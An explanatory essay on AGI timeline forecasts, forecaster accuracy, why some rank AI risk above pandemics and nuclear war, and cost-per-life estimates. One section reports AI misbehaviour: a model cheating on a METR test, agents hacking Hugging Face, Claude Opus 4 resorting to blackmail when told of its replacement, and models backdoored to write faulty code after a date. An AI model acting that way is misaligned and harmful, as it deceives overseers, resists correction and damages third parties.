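| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI automates | Late 2027 |
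| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the full model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first method gives 2027 even if AI never speeds up research any further, because progress is already faster than it used to be. The latest date is mid-2028, which the group says could be too late, because an exponential curve may be too cautious, or too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The fourth method gives December if their estimates are right, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

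Filtering instead starts with the many simulated futures the full model produces, each with its own assumptions about how quickly AI learns to code and do research. The group kept the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

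This is a legitimate way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. But when something happens that was very unlikely under the model, the model itself may be wrong, and its few surviving futures may be a poor guide to 2027. The group looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement might also be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, the same conversion puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2-fold, no higher than the figure the group used for May.

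The six results are also less independent than they look, because most rely on data from or about Anthropic. The group weighed all six together and concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction but went a little too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. For most decisions, the difference between slightly above and slightly below 50% hardly matters compared with the difference between either figure and the LEAP median.

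### How past forecasts have scored

Todd compared a range of forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had been too cautious.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
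| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
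| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, but on the first two questions he still expected much slower progress than occurred. On the maths problem, he had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes. He often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

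LEAP's experts made somewhat better forecasts about mathematics than the AI Impacts respondents. The median LEAP forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. But the experts disagreed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the chance at only 30%.

One forecast that initially looked too cautious may turn out to be roughly right. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. But the best models were still at about three hours in September. Todd's forecast of six hours would require the time horizon to double before the year ends.

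Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives AI company leaders a much worse record. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was also wrong in predicting that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest.

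These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts anything late as a failure. Agents and AI-written code both became common soon after the dates Altman and Amodei predicted. Musk's prediction was simply wrong. A success rate of 20% also means little with only five cases.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 can't be judged yet. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance and set out the milestones it implied. AI would have to complete most day-long engineering tasks inside a company by March 2026, and most tasks that take many months by September. He halved METR's time horizons to allow for harder conditions inside a company. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, halved to eight, was enough for the March milestone, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, also halved, fell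 far short of the September one. Progress was still faster than Greenblatt had extrapolated. He expected horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached both by the spring.

*AI 2027* has done fairly well by its authors' scoring, which measures the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at about 65%, and they later raised it to about 75%. By August the range was 70–90%. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The story's mid-2026 chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects, did not come true, and the authors say their biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI.

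The blog Second Thoughts points out that the 65% average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters' own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17% of what the story had predicted. This speed-up was the most important quantity in the story because the rest of the plot depends on it. A reply on the blog notes that company revenue has since exceeded the story's prediction. METR's assessment suggests that AI research has also sped up a great deal since then.

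### Hype, copying and one-way updates

The most common objection to early AGI forecasts is that AI company leaders profit from them, because investors will pay more for a company that may be about to build AGI. This incentive is real and probably helps explain why the leaders' predictions have tended to come early, but it cannot explain why forecasters with nothing to sell underestimated progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI company staff, academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The incentive is therefore a reason to discount the leaders' AGI forecasts, but much less of a reason to discount forecasts of fast progress in general.

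Critics of AI companies also have incentives. An organisation that warns about AGI gets more attention if people think AGI is close, and the AI Futures Project used its November forecast to call for an urgent pause. But the group publishes its model and its failures, so its claims are easier to check than a chief executive's remarks in an interview.

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. If nobody at the companies thought they could build an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen, so the fact that some do is weak evidence that it will. This reasoning is sound as long as the weight stays small, since people who join an AI company probably already believed in rapid progress.

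A more serious problem is that many of the best-known forecasters read and consult one another. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Greenblatt, in his article on Anthropic, thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra for comments or discussion. Todd, who scored the forecasters, also sits on the LEAP panel. In November, METR's assessment prompted many of these people to revise their dates within days of one another. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and that Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. An error in METR's assessment would affect every forecast revised because of it, so the November revisions are much closer to one new piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

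Forecasters still disagree too much to be merely copying each other, however. Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to an outcome he thought Anthropic considered about 50% likely. Within the AI Futures Project, the August dates for 90% confidence were 40 years apart.

The last complaint is that forecasters only ever move their dates earlier. A forecaster who expects to give "AGI by 2030" a higher probability next year should raise it now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests forecasters are reacting too slowly to the evidence. Without any news, dates should drift later, because each year that ends without AGI rules out the earliest possibilities.

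The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in late 2025, then shortened them three times in 2026. Among the LEAP participants who rated AI's importance twice, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much. Neither record looks like a rush in one direction. There are signs, though, that forecasters react slowly. Todd tends to choose a number between two trends, and Mowshowitz complains that many people who revised their forecasts in November already had most of the evidence months earlier. If slow reaction is the problem, the remedy is to move to earlier dates faster, which is the opposite of what most people who raise this objection want.

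### What a benchmark record can show about AGI

Someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 probably understands current AI better than someone who predicted them badly, so Todd's results are a reason to give the superforecasters' late dates for AGI less weight than their general reputation would suggest. But the questions from those 18 months were not independent tests. Reasoning models and faster progress after 2024 raised nearly all the scores together, so a forecaster who was right about that one change would look good on most of the questions.

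The forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Both results matter for forecasting AGI, which requires rapid technical progress and for that progress to carry over from tests to nearly all cognitive work. The cautious forecasters have not yet been shown wrong about how well it carries over.

AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to solve a major open maths problem until about 2054. The two dates come from surveys a year apart. AI solved such a problem first, while still failing at much ordinary work. The researchers badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability, and because they also got the order of events wrong, solving the problem is weaker evidence that AGI is close than their forecasts would have implied.

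Past predictions of when AGI will arrive are of limited use for judging forecasters' accuracy, because until AGI exists, such a prediction can only turn out wrong or remain open. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. These failures show that experts can be overconfident. They are little help in estimating how often such forecasts fail, since the archive collects only predictions that were false or are still undecided.

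The next few years will reveal more about forecasters' accuracy if they say in advance what would count as failure. Greenblatt proposed treating Anthropic's prediction as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research, most remote white-collar work or remote scientific research within a company. The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions, and judged two of its ten for the previous year correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But Lee points out that "AGI 2027" will be hard to grade because the report never defines AGI.

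## Why do some people rank AI risk above pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks AI risk slightly higher. Its top three problems, nearly tied, are losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower.

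The argument for this order, which Qureshi sets out for 80,000 Hours, has five premises:

1. AGI could arrive within about a decade.
2. It could then change the world very fast.
3. Such a change would carry risks of catastrophe, including human extinction.
4. Few people are working on those risks.
5. More people and money would reduce them.

The argument doesn't require the early date or the fast change to be likely. Qureshi thinks a 10% chance is enough to justify preparing. If there is a 10% chance of AGI followed by rapid change, and a 20% chance that the change ends in existential catastrophe, the combined chance is 2%, well above most published estimates for nuclear war. Speed matters because institutions react slowly. Governments took about 50 years to reach the Paris Agreement after the first scientific warnings about global warming.

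Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the main risks from AGI. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental groups, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. Qureshi doubts that AI companies and politicians will fill this gap on their own, because the companies make money by moving quickly and politicians need to win elections.

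Doubts about the date or the speed weaken this argument but don't refute it. Doubts about whether extra work helps are more damaging, because the size of a risk is no reason to spend money on it if nobody can reduce it.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The danger that 80,000 Hours ranks highest is losing control of AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI, so they reward behaviour that looks right, and a model can earn the reward by only appearing to do the job. An AI pursuing almost any long-term goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off, gather resources and deceive people who might interfere. If it could tell when it was in training, it might behave well until its developers released it. By the time anyone noticed, such systems might be running much of the economy and the armed forces, and people might be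 unable to regain control. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this problem is close to unsolvable with current methods. Many people at AI companies expect to solve it in the normal course of their work, and most AI safety researchers hold views between these two.

Milder forms of this behaviour already occur. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's June 2026 test, for example, though a model can cheat without seeking power. In a more serious case, outside a test, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, September 2026) mentions the hack, which Ryan Greenblatt helped to investigate independently. The hack shows that agents can break into another company's systems, but it does not by itself establish their motives, which are hard to determine even in controlled tests. In 2025 Anthropic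 gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails saying that a new model would replace it and implying that the engineer in charge was having an affair. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude resorted to blackmail in 90% of cases, and researchers still debate whether self-preservation was the reason.

A small group could also use obedient AI to seize power. Dictators today depend on large numbers of soldiers who might refuse an order, but one person could command an army of AI systems. A fast takeoff would also turn a company's or country's small lead in AI into a large one. Somebody might also hide a loyalty inside a model that other people use. Researchers have already made a model write secure code until a certain date and faulty code after it. Only tens of people work directly on this danger. Solving the control problem would not remove the danger and could make it worse, because a would-be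 dictator needs AI that reliably obeys.

The remaining route is misuse, above all to make pathogens. In 2006 *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post to show how lax the rules were, and biotechnology has become much cheaper since. An engineered disease could in theory combine the infectiousness of measles with the fatality rate of Ebola and spread for months before anyone had symptoms. AI could give the expertise to make one to people who lack it. By late 2025, tests suggested that the best models could already help non-specialists trying to build a bioweapon, and that determined users could get around the safeguards. This route does not require AGI or an AI with its own goals.

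80,000 Hours also worries about slower, less direct dangers. One country might attack another because it feared falling permanently behind in AI. Companies and armies might also hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals had, until people had little influence left.

### How likely is each catastrophe?

Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They cover existential catastrophes over the following century and are his own judgements, not the output of a model.

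The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates from 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

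| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Tournament specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the others even if everyone agreed, because they cover existential catastrophes, which can leave survivors, for example under a permanent dictatorship. But the specialists' estimate for AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups still considered AI the most likely cause of extinction and put its risk at about five times that of nuclear war.

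Surveys of AI researchers give similar or higher figures. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, and between a third and a half gave 10% or more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This doesn't show who is right, because learning the arguments may have made people worry, but people who were already worried also had more reason to learn them.

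All these numbers are judgements, and judgements about tiny probabilities can change greatly with the wording of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the specialists had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody has shown how much less, and even a tenfold effect would lower the AI researchers' estimate from 5% to 0.5%.

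The participants were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half the specialists dropped out. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pathogens and nuclear war as high, so part of the gap probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general. This is a reason to trust their ranking of the risks a little more than their estimates of each one.

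### Why debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, though the organisers had hoped that argument would bring the groups closer. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, and the institute paid bonuses for persuading others.

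The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The median among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

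Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Differences in their short-term predictions explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

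The two groups disagreed about what would happen once powerful AI existed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger. The worried group started from the record of more intelligent species driving others extinct, as people did to large mammals on most continents. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, surprisingly close to the worried group's 40%.

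The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Hugging Face hack is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though it demonstrates neither ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that specialists and people with excellent forecasting records did about equally well overall. This weakens the claim, made by one reader of the tournament's results, that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with such records. None of the 38 questions could test a forecast of extinction, so the scores give no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

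A donor who cannot tell which side is right still needs an estimate of the risk. If the worried group has a one in ten chance of being right about the 20%, and the sceptics are right otherwise, the overall risk is about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure. This is why people who rank AI first are often untroubled by the disagreement. But the same method would let any sufficiently alarming prediction dominate, so the donor still has to decide whether the worried group has even a one in ten chance of being right.

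### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A high probability is not enough to put a problem first, because money may do more good against a smaller one. Effective altruists therefore multiply the three factors by which they compare causes:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Each factor has its own units:

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
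- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar buys.

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million is a large percentage increase for a small field and a tiny one for a large field.

Here is a rough calculation for AI risk that counts only the lives of people alive today. On Ord's 10% estimate, and treating an existential catastrophe as the death of all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives. Solving 1% of the problem is therefore worth 8 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected grants for the year that add up to about $1.85 billion, so an extra $1 million raises the total by 0.054%. Nobody has measured tractability. Suppose that 1% more money removes 0.01% of the risk,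 so that doubling the budget would remove a bit less than 1% of it. Then $1 million saves

8,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.054 ≈ 4,300 lives

or one for about $230, against about $3,000 for GiveWell's best charities.

The table repeats the calculation with the tournament's estimates. It also applies the calculation to engineered pandemics, using the same guess about tractability. The pandemic results are ranges because they rely on an estimate, cited by 80,000 Hours, that the world spends the equivalent of $1 billion to $10 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics.

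| Source of the risk estimate | AI: cost per life saved | Engineered pandemics: cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | $230 | $380–$3,800 |
| Tournament specialists | $770 | $1,300–$13,000 |
| Superforecasters | $6,100 | $130,000–$1.3 million |

On Ord's figures or the specialists', AI safety costs much less per life saved than GiveWell's charities. On the superforecasters' figures, it costs about twice as much as the charities. The guess about tractability matters just as much. If extra money were a tenth as effective, AI safety would cost $2,300 per life on Ord's figures, only slightly less than the charities.

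The calculation is unfair to pandemics because it counts only those that kill everyone or nearly everyone. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 13.68% chance that a pandemic, natural or engineered, would reduce the world's population by 10% by 2100. That implies an expected loss of at least 109 million lives, and preventing those deaths would cost about $900 to $9,000 per life on the same assumptions. The range overlaps with the superforecasters' figure for AI. Donors who care mainly about people alive today therefore have much less reason to choose AI over pandemics than the extinction figures suggest. (Counting future generations would raise the value of preventing extinction enormously.)

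80,000 Hours does a similar calculation with people instead of money. It suggests that 10,000 people working on AI could lower the risk by 1%, which would be worth 80 million lives, or 8,000 per person. That is perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save by donating to global health over a career. But the figure of 80 million assumes that the risk falls by one percentage point. If the total risk is 10%, the 10,000 people would have to remove a tenth of it. If the superforecasters are right, the total risk is below 1%, so it couldn't fall that far. Cutting a 10% risk by 1% of its size would save 800 lives per person working on AI, about twice as many as the donor would save.

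### Is AI safety still neglected?

The argument took shape when the field was tiny, but the field has since grown quickly. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund lists about $570 million in 2025 grants from all the funders it tracks, and the total has more than tripled in a year, though some grants may appear twice. These figures cover grantmakers and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

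The number of people working on alignment and control has grown more slowly. 80,000 Hours puts it at around 1,000, based on a 2025 count of about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Both kinds of growth weaken the case for additional funding. By the formula, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third of the good it would have done in 2025.

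Whether that changes the ranking depends on the size of the risk. Using Ord's estimate and the same guess about tractability, an extra dollar would do more good in this field than at GiveWell's charities until the field spent about $24 billion a year. Using the superforecasters' estimate, that threshold is about $0.9 billion a year, which the field passed this year.

Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, TNW reports. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion annually for all causes, though the amount depends on the companies' eventual value.

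People who still call the field neglected reply that it lacks staff more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but funding has in fact grown much faster than the workforce. If the shortage is real, a skilled person who joins the field now adds more than before and a small donor adds less, so the case for choosing AI as a career has held up better than the case for donating to it.

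### Could extra work make things worse?

Tractability can be negative, meaning that work on AI risk can increase the risk. Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, and a more useful product brings in money and customers that speed up development. The standard example is training models on human ratings. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method in 2017, and it later helped make chatbots good enough to sell to the public. Publicising the power of AI may also attract people who want that power, and someone who joins a company to make it more careful also gives it another talented employee.

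80,000 Hours largely concedes the point. In its primer on AGI, Todd writes that it is extremely hard to know whether work in this field helps or harms, and that anyone who feels confident probably hasn't thought carefully enough. He notes that some people think nobody should work at the leading companies, while others want safety-minded staff at even the most reckless ones.

If a project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain, so the cost per life rises from $230 to $1,150. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero.

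The usual reply to the concern that safety work could speed up AI is to choose projects that are unlikely to do so. Better security makes dangerous models harder to steal, and testing what models can do gives governments earlier warning without improving the models much. Stockpiles of protective equipment would help against an engineered disease without helping AI companies. But this reply doesn't work for the whole field. Research on getting AI to follow instructions reliably is central to controlling it, and customers also want to buy AI that follows instructions reliably.

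### Precedents, and how AI affects the other risks

Pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed people on a huge scale, and no AI has come near to causing a comparable disaster. COVID-19 probably killed over 20 million people and cost the world more than $10 trillion. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war, and there have been several close calls since. A donor who distrusts long arguments about the future can reasonably prefer to fund work on dangers that have already caused great harm. Pandemics also have unusually concrete remedies. 80,000 Hours recommends monitoring waste water for fast-growing genetic material, stockpiling better protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light.

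People who put AI first reply that these are precedents for catastrophe, not extinction. Even a nuclear war that caused a global famine would probably leave more than half of humanity alive. No disaster has killed everyone, so estimates of extinction from any cause depend on judgement. This reply works if the aim is to prevent extinction, but if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible among people alive today, smaller disasters count too, and precedent is good evidence about those.

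AI could also make the other dangers worse. It could help someone design a pathogen, or frighten a nuclear power into attacking before a rival pulls ahead. Supporters of the ranking see this as another reason to work on AI, but it is equally a reason to work on pandemics. Protective equipment stops an engineered disease whether or not AI helped design it, and it works even if every attempt to control AI fails. Coefficient Giving has expanded its work on both, raising its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

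80,000 Hours ranks climate change lower because it finds nothing in the reports of the UN's climate panel to suggest that warming would end civilisation, though it accepts that warming will be hugely destructive, especially for the poorest people. Most of the Earth would stay habitable even with 6ºC of warming. On a pessimistic estimate, warming will make the world economy 30% smaller by 2100 than it would otherwise have been, but with normal growth people would still be about four times richer than today. Climate work also receives $6 billion to $10 billion a year from philanthropists and about $1.6 trillion in total finance, so by the formula another $1 million changes very little. That comparison treats all climate spending as equally useful, and a donor who found a neglected area could do far better than the average suggests.

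## Does an earlier arrival date make other causes less valuable?

Some effective altruists not only rank AI first but also think that if AGI is near, work on malaria, factory farming or nuclear weapons is almost useless, because AI will soon either solve those problems or make them irrelevant. Hayley Clatterbuck and a colleague who writes as arvomm (2025) examined this view in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* for Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good. They accept that AI projects may be the best ones available, but they dispute that an early date removes the reason for doing anything else.

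### Three arguments for dropping everything else

The most common argument is that AI will solve the other problems anyway. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon, do what people want, and deal with disease and poverty better than any charity could. In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) asks why anyone who believes this still spends money on those problems. A reader replied that even if AGI were certain to end all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them.

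Clatterbuck and arvomm add that problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and organisation that delivered them. They cite an estimate that this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Unlike malaria, factory farming also has an industry behind it, and meat companies will use AI to make it more profitable. An AI that reflects what most people want today might even expand factory farming, since most people buy its products.

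The authors' weakest point was that factories for lab-grown meat would take years to build. A reader replied that AI could design far more efficient factories and that investors made rich by AI could pay for many at once. The authors conceded this, and their case now depends on whether shoppers and lawmakers would accept the new meat. The argument that earlier AGI makes other causes less valuable is therefore strongest against slow research into something AI could invent, such as a new drug, and weakest against help that reaches people this year. It also assumes that AI will be aligned, so it gives no reason to neglect alignment work.

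A more pessimistic argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, and nothing else will matter afterward. Clatterbuck and arvomm reply that a nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet few people would drop everything to prevent one. Ord's figures make AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, but both writers regard this as a difference of degree. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, other projects keep their value in the remaining 90% of cases, and what they achieve beforehand has value in every case. Some disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, would also leave people and animals alive, and earlier work on democracy or animal welfare might then matter more.

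The best counterargument is that preventing extinction protects the results of every other project, so somebody who expects a catastrophe has a strong reason to work on AI whichever cause they care about. That is a good argument for AI work, but it doesn't make malaria nets less useful in the years before a catastrophe.

Other people expect AI to change prices, politics and values so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so they would rather save their money until conditions settle. Clatterbuck and arvomm object that more information is always on the way, so this reasoning could justify waiting forever. Some knowledge will also remain useful, such as what makes chickens suffer, and a charity that stops work loses its experts. The same unpredictability weakens the case for much of today's AI work.

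Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, take the unpredictability more seriously. They doubt that McDonald's would honour a pledge to buy cage-free eggs after AI had remade the economy, and note that the company might no longer exist. They would count a project's effects after such a transformation as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. This seems right as a default, but it is a reason to finish useful projects early rather than wait until the transformation is over.

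All three arguments assume that nearly everything in the future will depend on how one event goes. People have thought the same about nuclear weapons. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to keep some probability on a future in which other work still matters.

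Several readers thought Clatterbuck and arvomm had answered the wrong argument. One held that AI rarely undercuts other work but nearly always outweighs it, so a malaria project can be as good as ever and still do less good than an AI project. Clatterbuck agreed that undercutting would hardly matter if AI always outweighed other causes, but doubted that it did. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons, for example, become more valuable if AI gives more people the knowledge to use them. Whether AI outweighs a given cause depends on the usual comparison of scale, tractability and neglectedness, which an early arrival date doesn't settle by itself.

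Another reader proposed a milder claim, that AI removes perhaps 50% to 90% of the value of other work. The authors accepted that AI can greatly reduce the value of many projects, but rejected any single figure because it can also make others matter more.

### How soon does the work pay off?

A simple calculation shows why one figure cannot fit every project. Suppose that AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year, and that its arrival destroys a share L of the value of any project that has not yet paid off. A project that pays off after n years then keeps

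value kept = 1 − L × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

of its original value. The table gives the results for a 10% yearly chance and, for comparison, a 2% chance, which is roughly what the LEAP experts' forecasts imply for the years up to 2039.

| Years until the project pays off | 10% a year, AGI destroys all the value | 10% a year, AGI destroys half | 2% a year, AGI destroys all the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
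| 3 | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 60% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 52% | 55% |

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and would destroy all of a project's value, a one-year project keeps over four times as large a share of its value as a 15-year project. If AGI would destroy only half the value, the one-year project keeps about 1.6 times as large a share. The delay matters more than the cause a project belongs to, so two global health projects, or two AI safety projects, can belong in different rows of the table.

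Tristan Cook (2022) made an early version of this point in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*. Pain relief helps at once and then stops, while a better education or a new animal welfare law keeps helping for years. Suppose a slow project would do four times as much good as a quick one, but only after 15 years. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and would destroy all the value of both projects, the slow project is worth 4 × 0.21, or about 0.8, and a quick project that pays off within a year is worth 0.9. If AGI would destroy only half the value, the slow project is worth 2.4 and the quick one 0.95. Cook also suggests that charities prepare to spend quickly if they get a year's warning of AGI. One reader thought it almost a parody to respond to such a warning by buying short-term relief instead of trying to influence AGI.

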